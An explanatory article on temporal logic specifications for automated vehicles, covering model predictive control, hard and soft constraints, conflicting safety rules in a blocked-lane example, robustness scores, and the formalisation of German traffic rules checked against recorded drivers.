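# Temporal logic specifications for robots and vehicles, and what happens when safety rules conflict

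## Controllers, specifications and hard constraints

Temporal logic is a formal language for stating what must hold over time, with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". Engineers use it to write specifications, which state precisely what a robot or automated vehicle must and must not do. A specification might include the requirements "never cross the double line" and "get past the obstacle within ten seconds". A requirement written in temporal logic is either true or false of each drive, without the ambiguity of ordinary English, so software can check a planned movement against it or search for a movement that satisfies it.

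A controller is the software that computes how a machine moves. A common design treats each requirement as a condition that every acceptable plan must meet. This works well when such a plan exists, but in some traffic situations no plan meets all the requirements. Wu and Lyu (2026) write in *Feasibility Restoration under Conflicting STL Specifications with Pareto-Optimal Refinement* that a controller that strictly enforces every requirement then finds no solution and often falls back on "freezing". They connect this failure with reports of robotaxis that blocked an ambulance.

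### State, input and feedback

The state of a system is the set of numbers that describe its present condition well enough to predict what it will do next. For a car, position, heading and speed make a reasonable first choice. The inputs are the quantities that the controller sets directly, such as steering, throttle and brakes. The dynamics are the rule that leads from the present state and input to the next state. Engineers usually write it for discrete time steps:

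x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k), d(k))

Here k counts the steps, x is the state, u is the input, and d is the disturbance, meaning everything that acts on the system from outside. Suppose a car travels at 10 m/s and its controller updates every half second. If the input is braking at 2 m/s², then in the next state the car is just under 5 m further along the road and moving at 9 m/s.

A controller's model can also include other road users. *Diagnosis and Repair for Synthesis from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Ghosh, Sadigh and colleagues, 2016) models two cars approaching an intersection. The state includes the position and speed of both cars, and the input is the acceleration of the controlled car. The other car's acceleration is an outside influence that may, in the worst case, work against the controller.

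Because disturbances are hard to foresee, a controller rarely computes its inputs only once. *Introduction to Control* (Bernhardsson, 2020) uses cruise control as an example. The input is the throttle, the output is the car's speed, and the main disturbance is the slope of the road. A fixed throttle setting that holds the right speed on a flat road gives the wrong speed on a hill. In a feedback loop, the controller repeatedly measures the actual speed, compares it with the desired speed and adjusts the throttle according to the difference.

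### Model predictive control

Cruise control only has to correct an error that already exists. A car that must steer around something has to plan ahead, and for this both Ghosh and colleagues and Wu and Lyu use model predictive control (MPC). It has four steps:

1. Measure or estimate the current state.
2. Using the dynamics, search for the sequence of inputs that gives the best predicted movement over a fixed stretch of future time, the horizon.
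3. Apply the first input of that sequence.
4. At the next time step, measure again and compute a new sequence from the new state.

With half-second steps and a horizon of 10 s, the controller chooses 20 accelerations and 20 steering angles together. The car carries out only the first of each before the controller plans again. This replanning makes MPC a form of feedback, because if the road is more slippery than the model predicted, the next plan starts from where the car actually is.

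*Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning* (Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues, 2026) also uses this method, but to heat a simulated house in Brussels rather than to control a vehicle. The controller sets the heat pump for the next 15 minutes by planning a full day in 96 steps of 15 minutes, using the weather forecast.

### Costs and constraints

"Best" in the second step needs a definition. The usual one is a cost function, a formula that gives each candidate plan a number, with lower numbers for better plans. Gerdes and Thornton (2016), in *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles*, give a simple one for steering a car along a desired path:

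J = C₁ · Σ e(i)² + C₂ · Σ |δ(j+1) − δ(j)|

The first sum adds up the squared distances e between the predicted path and the desired one. The second adds up the changes in the steering angle δ from one step to the next. The cost function is meant to trade these off, and the weights C₁ and C₂ set how much each sum counts. Both large and small values of C₂ can be valid, but a larger one makes the car steer more gently and drift a little further from its path.

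Some objectives, such as not hitting a pedestrian, seem wrong to trade against others. Gerdes and Thornton give two reasons not to rely on making the penalty for hitting a pedestrian a thousand or a million times larger than the penalty for a change of steering angle. When one penalty is orders of magnitude larger than the others, the mathematics can become poorly conditioned, and the controller may produce extreme or rapidly changing inputs. Adding the penalties together also obscures the designers' intent that the car should avoid the collision however abruptly it has to steer.

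A constraint removes from the search every plan that fails a condition, and the cost function ranks only the plans that remain. The lecture slides *MPC Course v1* (2019) give the example of a racing car whose controller minimises lap time (the cost) while avoiding other cars and staying on the road (the constraints). Gerdes and Thornton compare minimising a cost to consequentialism, which judges acts by their results, and obeying a constraint to deontological ethics, which judges them by rules. They recommend constraints against collisions and costs for most traffic law, because human drivers already weigh traffic law against other aims. Drivers roll through stop signs, exceed the speed limit by a few miles per hour, and cross a double yellow line to get round a double-parked car.

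Some constraints describe physical limits, such as the car's greatest braking force or tightest turn. Others are boundaries that designers have decided the car should not cross. Both appear in the optimisation problem as equations or inequalities, but only the designers' boundaries can be relaxed when the constraints cannot all be met.

### Hard, soft and infeasible

A hard constraint is a condition that every acceptable solution must meet, whatever the cost. A soft constraint is a condition that the solution may violate at a stated price. Liebeskind and colleagues write the same problem both ways. Let ℓ(k) be the ordinary cost at step k, and let c(k) be the amount of violation, which is zero exactly when the controller keeps the rule. The hard version is:

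minimise Σ ℓ(k), subject to c(k) = 0 at every step

The soft version moves the violation into the sum, with a weight w greater than zero:

minimise Σ [ℓ(k) + w · c(k)]

A problem is feasible if at least one sequence of inputs meets all its hard constraints, and infeasible if none does. Feasibility depends on the system's current state as well as on the constraints. *Model Predictive Control using MATLAB* (2023) illustrates this with three candidate input sequences. All three are feasible from a state well inside the permitted region, but two of them leave the region when they start from a state near its edge. From a state even closer to the edge, perhaps none would be feasible.

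When a control problem is infeasible, no input satisfies all the constraints, and the original rules don't specify what to do instead. In a simulation in the tutorial *Implementation of Linear Model Predictive Control* (2021), the system reaches a point from which no input keeps it within its limits, so the solver raises an error and the simulation stops. A real machine's motors would still need some input. Gracia, Krupa and colleagues (2025), who control a simulated chemical reactor in *Artificial-reference tracking MPC with probabilistically validated performance on industrial embedded systems*, note that an MPC with hard constraints then needs an auxiliary controller to take over. Liebeskind and colleagues likewise say that for heating systems, the designer has to define the behaviour in the infeasible case separately.

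Softening the constraints removes the gap, since a plan that breaks a rule is then penalized rather than ruled out. Gracia and colleagues soften all their constraints except the limits on the plan's first input, which stay hard because the actuators must carry out that input.

Softening a constraint means that somebody must choose its weight, and the choice matters a good deal. In the heating study, c measured how far the room temperature strayed outside a comfort band. At the lowest weights the optimal plan was to leave the heating off, and the violation was 2,390 kelvin-hours (one kelvin-hour is one degree outside the band for one hour). At the largest weight in the main comparison, w = 2, the MPC controller reduced this to 6.47. The hard version reached 4.34 but used 6.8% more energy. The energy needed to avoid each further kelvin-hour rose with the weight, and was about a hundred times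 higher for the hard version than in the middle of the range.

The hard version did not reach zero because the rule could not always be kept, a problem that also arises with vehicles. A test run could begin with the room already outside the comfort band, and the house had no cooling, so no controller could have kept the rule at every step. This made the hard problem infeasible, so Liebeskind and colleagues implemented it as a soft one with a weight of 1,000. The study covers one simulated house with perfect forecasts, and a cold room is a less serious failure than a scraped truck. It does show that a rule the designer intends as hard can be soft in the software.

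### The blocked lane

The same difficulty arises for vehicles on an ordinary street. Gerdes and Thornton simulate a car on a two-lane road with an obstacle in its lane. When they treat both lane boundaries as hard constraints, the car stays stopped behind the obstacle, and the two together form a larger obstacle for everyone behind. When they treat the boundaries as soft constraints, the car drives around the obstacle. Thornton (2018), in *Autonomous vehicle motion planning with ethical considerations*, studied the problem with a real automated vehicle on an obstructed two-lane road with a double yellow line. New Atlas reported of the Stanford work that a car allowed to cross the line can cross as little as possible and pass close to the obstacle, which Thornton thought could be "very uncomfortable" for the passenger on that side, or it can move farther out and leave plenty of room.

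Wu and Lyu describe a sharper form of the conflict, with an ambulance approaching, a double line, and a minimum clearance to obstacles. Illustrative numbers make it possible to check. A truck has broken down at the kerb, with no way round on that side. Between its other side and the double centre line there are 2.2 m of road. A car 2.0 m wide stands behind the truck, and an ambulance stands behind the car. The opposite lane is empty. The car has three rules:

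- **Clearance:** keep at least 0.5 m from the truck.
- **Line:** do not cross the double centre line.
- **Progress:** travel the 12 m that take the car past the truck within 10 s.

The road is too narrow. The car and its clearance take up 2.0 + 0.5 = 2.5 m, but the road has only 2.2 m available, which is 0.3 m too little. The car does have enough time. Covering twelve metres in ten seconds requires an average speed of 1.2 m/s, about walking pace, and a car starting from rest can do it with a steady acceleration of 0.24 m/s².

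Let g be the gap between the car and the truck as it passes, and e the distance by which the car sticks out over the line. The gap and the car together fill the available road plus whatever the car borrows from the opposite lane:

g + 2.0 = 2.2 + e, and so g = 0.2 + e

The clearance rule requires g to be at least 0.5 m, so e must be at least 0.3 m. The line rule requires e to be no greater than zero, so g can be at most 0.2 m. No value of e satisfies both rules. If the car chooses a value of e between 0 and 0.3 m, it breaks both, and reducing one violation by a centimetre increases the other by a centimetre.

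| What the car does | Gap to truck | Distance over line | Past the truck in 10 s? | Rules broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waits behind the truck | at least 0.5 m | 0 | no | progress |
| Passes with full clearance | 0.5 m | 0.3 m | yes | line |
| Passes inside the line | 0.2 m | 0 | yes | clearance |
| Splits the shortfall | 0.3 m | 0.1 m | yes | clearance and line |

The car can satisfy any two of the three rules, but not all three at once. None of them is unreasonable on its own, and no sensor has failed. Better steering would not help, because the street is 0.3 m too narrow.

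Waiting, the first row of the table, can look neutral, but it breaks the progress rule. A designer who makes stopping the fallback has in effect ranked that rule below the other two, perhaps without meaning to. A car may also stop even when all its hard constraints can be met. If clearance and the line are hard constraints and progress is only a term in the cost function, waiting is a permitted plan, and the controller will select it as the best one available. This happens in Gerdes and Thornton's simulation. The two cases look identical from the ambulance, but they need different remedies. The first needs a rule for what to do when no plan is acceptable, and the second needs a different choice of which rules are hard.

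Many drivers would see that the lane is empty and cross the line, but whether an automated car should is disputed. Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* argues that such a car may break the law only when it must to avoid a collision, for example by crossing a double yellow line to avoid a bicycle. On that view, the car behind the truck should probably wait, since it can do so without hitting anything. Gerdes and Thornton (2016) treated obeying traffic law mostly as one aim to weigh against others, and on their view crossing 0.3 m into an empty lane is a small violation. A list of hard constraints that includes all three rules cannot express either position, which leaves open what a controller should do when its rules permit no action.

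## How temporal logic states a safety requirement

The three rules for the car behind the truck leave some timing unclear when stated in English. "Keep at least 0.5 m from the truck" has no end time, and it is unclear when the ten seconds in "travel 12 m within 10 s" begin. A temporal logic formula removes this ambiguity because each of its operators applies to a definite stretch of time. Temporal logic reached the form that vehicle engineers use in stages, each of which added something that driving rules need.

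### From "eventually" to "within ten seconds"

Early methods for proving programs correct dealt with programs that compute a result and stop. An operating system normally runs without stopping, so Pnueli (1977), in *The Temporal Logic of Programs*, proposed describing how a program's state develops over time. He focused on invariances, which are properties that hold throughout a run, and eventualities, which state that whenever one situation arises, another follows sooner or later. For example, an operating system might grant every request sooner or later. Pnueli had software in mind, but he noted that the same framework covers programs that move physical objects, such as those that drive robots. Manna and Pnueli (1981), in *Verification of Concurrent Programs*, later applied temporal logic to programs that run side by side.

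The language that grew out of this work is linear temporal logic (LTL). Its building blocks are atomic propositions, simple statements such as "the light is red" that are true or false at each step. "Not", "and", "or" and "implies" combine them as in ordinary logic, and temporal operators place them in time. Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues (2023), in *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, define the operators over an endless sequence of steps:

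- Always p, written □p: p is true now and at every later step.
- Eventually p, written ◇p: p is true now or at some later step.
- p until q, written p U q: q is true now or at some later step, and p is true at every step before that one.

"Until" is the most basic of the three operators because the other two can be defined from it. "Eventually p" is short for "true until p", and "always p" means that "not p" is never true. "Until", written U, can also express which vehicle goes first. At a four-way stop where car A arrived before car B, the rule is (B waits) U (A enters).

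Wongpiromsarn and colleagues take examples from the DARPA Urban Challenge, a competition for driverless vehicles. The rule against collisions becomes □(footprint ∩ obstacles = ∅), meaning that the vehicle's footprint never overlaps an obstacle. A speed rule becomes □(in slow zone ⇒ speed ≤ limit), and the task of reaching a checkpoint becomes ◇(at checkpoint).

A rule about ambulances shows what LTL lacks:

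□(ambulance behind ⇒ ◇ lane clear)

Whenever an ambulance is behind the car, the car eventually clears the lane. A car that does so an hour later satisfies the formula. Pnueli had knowingly set this matter aside, remarking that whether a system responds within 10 milliseconds or 10 seconds is a separate kind of question. Metric temporal logic (MTL), which dates from 1990, answers it by attaching a time interval to each operator:

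□(ambulance behind ⇒ ◇[0,10] lane clear)

The car now has ten seconds. LTL is the special case of MTL in which every interval runs from zero to infinity. Exact timing makes formulas harder to analyse by computer, so Alur et al. banned intervals that consist of a single instant, such as "exactly ten seconds later". An algorithm can always decide whether a formula in the remaining language, MITL, can be satisfied, though the memory it needs may grow exponentially with the formula's length.

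MTL still treats "lane clear" as a plain fact, so a programmer has to decide elsewhere how much room counts as clear. Signal temporal logic (STL) brings that decision into the formula. Maler and Ničković, in *Monitoring Properties of Analog and Mixed-Signal Circuits*, describe it as MTL with numerical predicates, meaning inequalities between a measured signal and a number. They introduced it in 2004 and used it for electronic circuits, whose voltages vary continuously, as a car's position and speed do. Let b be the distance in metres to an ambulance behind the car, and w the width in metres of the road that the car leaves free. With G for "always" and F for "eventually", the usual letters in STL, the rule becomes:

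G[0,60] (b < 50 → F[0,10] (w > 3))

At every moment of the next minute, if an ambulance is less than 50 m behind, then at some moment in the following ten seconds the car leaves more than 3 m free. The ten seconds start at the moment being checked, not at the start of the drive.

The formula is precise, but it is a poor rule because a car that pulls aside for only an instant every ten seconds satisfies it, and no ambulance could get past. An example from Maler and Ničković shows how to fix this. It requires a voltage to drop below a threshold within 600 time units of a trigger and then stay there for at least 300. Applied to the car, the same pattern gives F[0,10] G[0,5] (w > 3), which means that within ten seconds the car must make room and keep it for five seconds. Checking the whole rule then requires 60 + 10 + 5 = 75 seconds of data, a figure Ghosh and colleagues call the formula's bound.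 They also regard the difficulty of writing correct specifications as a major obstacle to using such methods in practice.

### Safety and liveness

Computer scientists divide requirements into two classes. A safety property, such as "never collide", requires that nothing bad ever happens. Any violation occurs at an identifiable moment, and nothing the system does afterwards can undo it. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. No finite stretch of driving can violate it, because the good thing may still happen later.

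Operators can be nested, and their order matters. For example, □◇(at depot) requires a delivery robot to keep returning to its depot, while ◇□(at depot) requires it to eventually stay there forever. In LTL, the ambulance rule has the form □(p ⇒ ◇q), which Wongpiromsarn and colleagues call a response property.

A vehicle's specification needs both safety and liveness rules, because a car that never leaves its parking space satisfies nearly every rule that begins with "always". Liveness rules are meant to exclude such behaviour, but they are weak without a deadline. A car that waits behind a truck with an ambulance behind it has not violated "eventually pass the truck" after ten seconds, or even after ten hours.

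Adding a deadline to a requirement to reach a goal makes it a safety property in the technical sense. "Pass the truck within ten seconds" is one, even though its formula uses the operator "eventually", because a vehicle that hasn't passed the truck after ten seconds has definitely broken the rule. All three blocked-lane rules are safety properties by this definition, but in everyday speech only the clearance and line rules are about safety. The technical definition therefore doesn't help a designer decide which rule matters more.

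### Robustness

A true-or-false verdict hides how close a system came to breaking a rule. Fainekos and Pappas (2009), in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, show two signals under the rule that whenever a signal drops below −10, it must rise above 10 within two time units. Both satisfy it, but one only barely, and a little random noise is enough to make that one fail. Robustness measures the difference. In STL it is a number that is positive when a signal satisfies a formula, negative when it violates it, and larger in size the further the signal is from the borderline. (Machine-learning researchers use the same word for something else.)

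The calculation starts with single inequalities and works outwards through the formula:

- For x ≥ c, the robustness is x − c. For x ≤ c, it is c − x.
- "Not" reverses the sign.
- "And" takes the smaller of the two values, and "or" takes the larger.
- "Always" takes the minimum over its interval.
- "Eventually" takes the maximum over its interval.

Suppose a car's recorder measures the gap to the vehicle ahead four times, at half-second intervals, and finds 12, 9, 6 and 8 m. For the rule "always at least 5 m", the margins are 7, 4, 1 and 3 m, and the robustness is the smallest of these, 1 m. If the third gap had been 4 m, the robustness would have been −1 m. For the rule "eventually at least 10 m", the margins are 2, −1, −4 and −2 m, and the robustness is the largest, 2 m. Joining the two rules with "and" gives the smaller of their robustness values, 1 m.

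"Until" combines both operations. Suppose the rule is "keep at least 5 m until the car has travelled 8 m", and the car has travelled 0, 5, 10 and 15 m at four successive measurements. For each measurement, the calculation takes the smaller of the distance travelled minus 8 m and the smallest gap margin so far. This gives −8, −3, 1 and 1 m. The robustness is the largest of these values, 1 m.

Fainekos and Pappas prove that any other signal that always stays closer to the original than the robustness value also satisfies the formula. A robustness of 1 m therefore means that the car kept the 5 m rule even if every measured gap was wrong by up to 0.9 m. The calculated value can be smaller than the disturbance the signal could actually tolerate. For example, "the gap is at least 5 m or less than 5 m" is always true, so no disturbance can make it false, but at a gap of 5.1 m the recursive calculation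 gives a robustness of only 0.1 m.

### The blocked lane in formulas

The three rules for the car behind the truck can now be written in full. Time starts when the car sets off. As before, g is the gap to the truck and e is how far the car sticks out over the double line. The distance the car has travelled is p. All three are in metres.

- Clearance: G[0,10] (g ≥ 0.5)
- Line: G[0,10] (e ≤ 0)
- Progress: F[0,10] (p ≥ 12)

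The specification joins them with "and", so its robustness is the smallest of the three values. The next table gives the robustness of each plan, assuming that a waiting car stands 0.5 m behind the truck and that a passing car covers exactly 12 m in the ten seconds.

| What the car does | Clearance | Line | Progress | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waits behind the truck | 0 | 0 | −12 | −12 |
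| Passes with full clearance | 0 | −0.3 | 0 | −0.3 |
| Passes inside the line | −0.3 | 0 | 0 | −0.3 |
| Splits the shortfall | −0.2 | −0.1 | 0 | −0.2 |

A zero here means the car only just keeps the rule. (Ghosh and colleagues build their formulas from strict inequalities, so exactly zero counts as a violation.) All four totals are negative, which agrees with the earlier finding that no plan keeps all three rules.

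The totals also rank the plans, with splitting the shortfall first and waiting last, but this ranking depends on the units. Falling 12 m short counts as forty times as bad as crossing a line by 0.3 m because both are measured in metres, not because anyone made that judgement about driving. If an engineer writes the progress rule in kilometres, its value for the waiting car becomes −0.012 and waiting moves from last place to first, even though the rule means the same and each plan still satisfies or breaks the same rules.

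### Worst moments and mixed units

The same problem is more obvious when rules concern different quantities, such as a length and a speed, because their minimum has no physical meaning. Suppose a car keeps 1 m more than its required gap and drives 0.5 m/s below the speed limit. "And" takes the smaller number, 0.5, so the speed rule determines the result. If speed is measured in kilometres per hour instead, the speed margin is 1.8. The smaller number is then 1, so the gap rule determines the result.

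Engineers can divide each margin by a reference value before comparing them. If the reference values are a required gap of 5 m and a speed limit of 10 m/s, margins of 1 m and 0.5 m/s become 0.2 and 0.05, which don't depend on the units. But engineers still have to choose the reference values, which has much the same effect as choosing weights in a cost function.

A second weakness is that robustness depends only on the worst moment. A car that keeps gaps of 12, 9, 6 and 8 m gets the same robustness as one that stays at 6 m throughout. A car whose gap drops to 4 m once gets −1 m, the same as a car that follows at 4 m for the whole drive. This also makes it harder for software to search for better plans, because improving any moment other than the worst doesn't change the robustness.

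One way to make the other moments count is to average the margins. The mean of 7, 4, 1 and 3 is 3.75 m, against 1 m for the car that stays at 6 m. But a plain average can hide a violation. If the third gap is 4 m, the margins are 7, 4, −1 and 3, and their mean is still 3.25 m although the car has broken the rule. A safer version counts safe moments as zero whenever the drive contains a violation, then averages over the whole drive. The single dip to 4 m then gives −0.25 m and a constant gap of 4 m gives −1 m, so the result reflects duration and stays negative for any violation. However, this version understates brief, severe violations. One moment at a gap of 1 m, with safe gaps otherwise, also gives −1 m. Averaging also loses Fainekos and Pappas's guarantee, since a disturbance of 2 m could break the rule in the drive with an average of 3.75 m.

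Smoothing keeps closer to the original definition. It replaces the minimum of n margins m₁ to mₙ with a formula in which every margin has some influence:

smooth minimum = −(1/k) · ln(e^(−k·m₁) + … + e^(−k·mₙ))

The number k sets how strongly the worst margin dominates. With k = 10, the original drive gets almost exactly 1 m and the car that stays at 6 m gets 0.86 m. With k = 1, they get 0.83 m and −0.39 m, so the second car appears to have broken a rule that it kept. The smooth minimum is never above the true one and never more than ln(n)/k below it, so a positive value for an "always" rule means the car kept the rule. The corresponding smooth maximum can be above the true one, so an "eventually" rule can get a positive value even though the car never did what the rule requires. Neither smoothing nor averaging solves the problem of mixed units.

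All these variants change only the score, so the formula keeps its meaning and the conflict between the truck, the line and the deadline remains. The discussion of relaxed rules covers what happens when a controller maximises robustness under such a conflict.

### Why engineers write formulas

Wongpiromsarn and colleagues want a specification language to cover many kinds of property, to stay fairly close to the way designers express themselves, and to have a mathematical basis so that software can work with it. English prose has no such basis. A hand-tuned cost function does, but it only ranks drives. If one drive scores 41 and another 45, we can't tell from the scores whether the car crossed the line in either drive.

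The most familiar argument for formulas, that each has a single meaning, holds only after everyone has agreed on the definitions, and published definitions differ. For example, a traffic light that changes from red to green satisfies "red until green" under the LTL definition above. Ghosh and colleagues define "until" so that the first part must still be true when the second becomes true. The light would have to be red and green at once, so no working traffic light could satisfy the formula. Maler and Ničković's definition doesn't require the first part to hold at that moment, or even at the start. Such differences are easy to settle once somebody notices them, unlike the meaning of a phrase such as "a safe distance".

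Software can also check recorded drives against a formula. Maler and Ničković built a tool that checks circuit simulations in the same way, and applied it to a flash memory design and a memory interface from industrial partners. They say this kind of monitoring can catch faults but can't guarantee that a design is correct, because it covers only recorded or simulated runs.

Even within one run, the recorder can miss something between two measurements. In the example with gaps of 12, 9, 6 and 8 m, if the gap can't change faster than 6 m/s, it can't have fallen below 5.5 m. If it can change at 10 m/s, it could have dipped to 4.5 m between the last two measurements. Fainekos and Pappas derive conditions of this kind, under which a verdict on the samples also holds for the continuous signal. No recording can show a violation of a liveness requirement that has no deadline.

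A third advantage is that rules combine easily. Joining a new formula to the others with "and" doesn't change their meaning, whereas adding a term to a cost function shifts the balance among the existing terms. The combined rules may still be impossible to satisfy, as in the blocked lane example. The clearance and line rules in that example have real counterparts in two official Singapore driving handbooks, which Wongpiromsarn and colleagues compare. One handbook advises a gap of one metre when passing a parked vehicle, and the other prohibits crossing a solid double white line.

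The most ambitious reason to state a requirement in temporal logic is to prove that a system meets it. Testing can easily miss faults that arise only when several components interact. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues describe a vehicle with three simple components: a path planner, a safety system that braked when the vehicle strayed from its path towards an obstacle, and a steering controller that limited how fast the wheels could turn at low speed. In a tight turn beside a concrete barrier, the vehicle couldn't steer fast enough and drifted towards the barrier. The safety system then slowed it down, which tightened the steering limit further. The vehicle could end up stuck at the corner, stuttering in the middle of an intersection. A later analysis traced the fault to an unlucky choice of parameters.

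Pnueli's method for proving an invariance is induction: show that the property holds at the start, and that no permitted step can destroy it. Suppose a car approaches a stationary truck, and at each step moves forward by half of whatever gap remains beyond 5 m. Then:

g(k+1) = g(k) − ½ · (g(k) − 5) = 5 + ½ · (g(k) − 5)

If the gap is at least 5 m now, the right-hand side is at least 5 m, and so is the gap at the next step. The car therefore satisfies □(g ≥ 5) from every permitted starting point and for any number of steps. No collection of recordings could establish this. To prove that something eventually happens, Pnueli uses a quantity that counts down to the goal. From a gap of 12 m, this car comes within 6 m of the truck after three steps, but it never satisfies "eventually the gap is exactly 5 m", because each step covers only half of the remaining distance. Fainekos and Pappas give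 a similar warning about a signal that decays towards zero without reaching it.

However, the proof is about the equation. If the real car rolls further than the equation predicts, or if its sensor overestimates every gap by 0.5 m, the real gap can fall below 5 m even if the proof is correct. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues stress that formal guarantees apply to the model, not the actual system.

Rules of the form "if this, then that" also have a gap, because they are true whenever the "if" part is false. The ambulance rule applies only when b, the measured distance to an ambulance, is below 50 m. If the car's software fails to recognise the ambulance, b never falls below 50 m in the recorded data, and the car passes an automatic check of the rule even with an ambulance right behind it.

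## Turning traffic rules into formulas

Unlike the blocked-lane rules, traffic law often doesn't give exact numbers. Germany's road traffic regulation, the StVO, requires a driver behind another vehicle to keep "a sufficient distance" to stop safely even if that vehicle brakes suddenly. Software can't check a distance against the word "sufficient", so someone has to decide how many metres are enough before writing the formula.

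In *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (2020), Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues turned German motorway rules into temporal logic formulas. They explain that traffic rules are usually imprecise because courts must be able to judge cases with little evidence. An automated vehicle records the traffic around it, so it can check a much more precise rule.

### From a legal sentence to a formula

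Their method has four steps. Engineers first collect everything relevant to a rule, including the statute, court decisions and lawyers' advice. They then restate the rule in ordinary but exact language that lawyers can still check. Next they define the predicates, which are true-or-false statements such as "these two vehicles are in the same lane". Finally they combine the predicates into a formula of metric temporal logic.

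The exact restatement of the distance rule is that the car must stay far enough behind every vehicle ahead in its lane to avoid a collision, even if one or several of them suddenly stop. The restatement also covers vehicles that cut in. If one of them takes away the safe distance, the car has a fixed time to restore it. With that time set to three seconds, the formula is:

G( same lane ∧ in front ∧ ¬O[0,3](cutting in ∧ P ¬cutting in) ⇒ safe distance )

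Two of these operators refer to the past. O ("once") means at some moment in the past interval, and P ("previously") means at the step before. "Cutting in now but not in the previous step" marks the moment a cut-in begins. The whole formula therefore means that the car always keeps a safe distance from any vehicle ahead in the same lane that did not begin to cut in during the last three seconds.

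Each predicate needs its own definition. One vehicle is in front of another if its rear bumper is further along the road than the other's front bumper. The safe distance comes from comparing how far each vehicle travels before it stops:

d = v²/(2a) − v′²/(2a′) + v · t

Here v and v′ are the speeds of the car and the vehicle ahead, a and a′ are their maximum decelerations, and t is the car's reaction time. Maierhofer and colleagues set a to 10 m/s², a′ to 10.5 m/s² and t to 0.3 s. If both vehicles travel at 30 m/s (108 km/h), the safe distance is 45.0 − 42.9 + 9.0 = 11.1 m.

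The distance depends heavily on these choices. Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020), in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, used a reaction time of 1 s, which would raise the 11 m to 32 m if nothing else changed. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning*, a survey of the field by Manas, Keser and Knoll (2025), mentions a German rule of thumb of half the speedometer reading in metres, which gives 54 m.

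The three-second grace period matters as much as the distance. Suppose another vehicle cuts in 6 m ahead, also at 30 m/s. Without the grace period, the car would immediately break the rule, whatever it did. The grace period lets it comply by braking gently at 0.5 m/s² for three seconds. The gap grows to 8.25 m, and the required distance falls to 6.3 m because the car is now slower than the vehicle ahead.

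In *Predictive Monitoring of Traffic Rules*, Gressenbuch and Althoff rewrote three of the motorway rules in STL so that each has a robustness value. They used these values to predict when drivers would break the rules. In the first safe-distance example, a gap of 15 m has a robustness of 3.9 m. The value for cutting in is the smallest of several quantities, some in metres and one in radians, so the problem of mixed units arises again.

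### Checking the formulas against human drivers

Maierhofer and colleagues checked their rules on more than 2,500 vehicles, nearly all from highD, a collection of drone recordings of German motorways. Each recording lasted several seconds.

| Rule | Vehicles that kept it |
|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance | 62.9% |
| Keep to the speed limits | 77.9% |
| Do not brake abruptly without reason | 94.9% |
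| Do not drive faster than traffic on the left | 99.2% |
| Do not impede the traffic flow | 99.8% |
| Do not stop | 100% |
| Do not reverse or make a U-turn | 100% |
| Form an emergency lane in congestion | 100% |
| All of the above | 36.6% |

The 100% figures are not very informative because the recordings contain no situations that would test those rules. The 62.9% is more striking because the distance rule is lenient. It assumes a reaction time of 0.3 s, and a longer one would require larger gaps, so even fewer drivers would have complied.

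Few vehicles broke more than one rule. The shares that broke each rule add up to 65.3%, and 63.4% of vehicles broke at least one, so at most 1.8% can have broken two or more. Most drivers who followed too closely did not also drive too fast. The share that kept every rule is therefore far below the share that kept any given rule.

Because each formula begins with "always", a vehicle violates it by breaking the rule even for a moment. Esterle and colleagues instead measured the share of time that vehicles broke the rules in recordings of dense merging traffic. Drivers were too close to the vehicle ahead about 8% of the time in Germany and about 4% in China. Roughly one lane change in four left too little distance to the vehicle behind. They also used the recordings to find errors in their own definitions, reasoning that a rule nearly everybody breaks is probably written wrongly.

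In 2022, *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, by Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff, extended this work to junctions and checked its formulas against recordings from two German junctions controlled by signs. Almost all drivers gave way when they should have, and about 90% satisfied the stop-sign rule. The second figure overstates how well drivers obeyed stop signs, because most vehicles in the recordings never passed one and so satisfied the formula automatically. If a fifth of the vehicles had passed one, for instance, an overall 90% would mean that half of those drivers failed to stop properly. Most violators rolled through slowly, as Gerdes and Thornton said drivers do, and some stopped on the line or just after it. In simulation, 18% of vehicles broke the traffic-light rule, most of them by stopping slightly too late.

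We can't tell from a low compliance rate alone whether the drivers or the formula was at fault. A driver who rolls through a stop sign breaks both the law and the formula, but one who stops at the line for two seconds, gives way and drives on obeys the sign and still violates a formula that requires a three-second stop.

### Words without numbers

The three-second limit is one of many thresholds the engineers had to supply. Both formalisations by Maierhofer and colleagues list these thresholds as user-defined parameters.

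| Expression | What the formula uses |
|---|---|
| Braking abruptly | harder than 2 m/s², if no vehicle is ahead |
| Impeding the traffic flow | at least 54 km/h below the speed the car could properly drive |
| Being in congestion | at least three vehicles ahead in the lane at 10 km/h or less |
| Driving slightly faster than traffic on the left | by less than 20 km/h |
| Stopping at a stop sign | no faster than 0.1 m/s for 3 s, within 1 m of the line |
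| Endangering a vehicle at a junction | for example, being in its path less than 1 s before it arrives |

Some of these numbers have better legal support than others. The StVO allows overtaking only at a "substantially higher speed" than the other vehicle. Esterle and colleagues found a court ruling that put this at 10 km/h for trucks and, for lack of anything better, used the same figure for cars. Combined with the figures in the table, this has the odd result that a car going 15 km/h faster than its neighbour is "substantially" faster when it overtakes on the left but only "slightly" faster when it passes a queue on the right. Both readings may be reasonable in context, but a programmer can't define either word once and reuse the definition in other rules.

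Other phrases can't be reduced to a number. The StVO requires a driver who has overtaken to move back to the right "as soon as possible". Because that duty has several exceptions, Esterle and colleagues turned it into a ban on moving back before there is a safe distance to the vehicle behind, so a car that stays in the left lane for an hour satisfies the new rule. The law also forbids driving so slowly as to impede traffic "without good reason". A formula can compare speeds, but it needs a separate list of good reasons.

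One response is to base the thresholds on how people drive. Manas and colleagues describe a compliance monitor whose designers studied hundreds of recorded lane changes to decide how much sideways movement counts as interfering with another car. They also describe a system that allows 5% above the speed limit, to match actual enforcement. This approach works where ordinary driving is acceptable. The motorway figures suggest that a following-distance rule set this way would permit tailgating.

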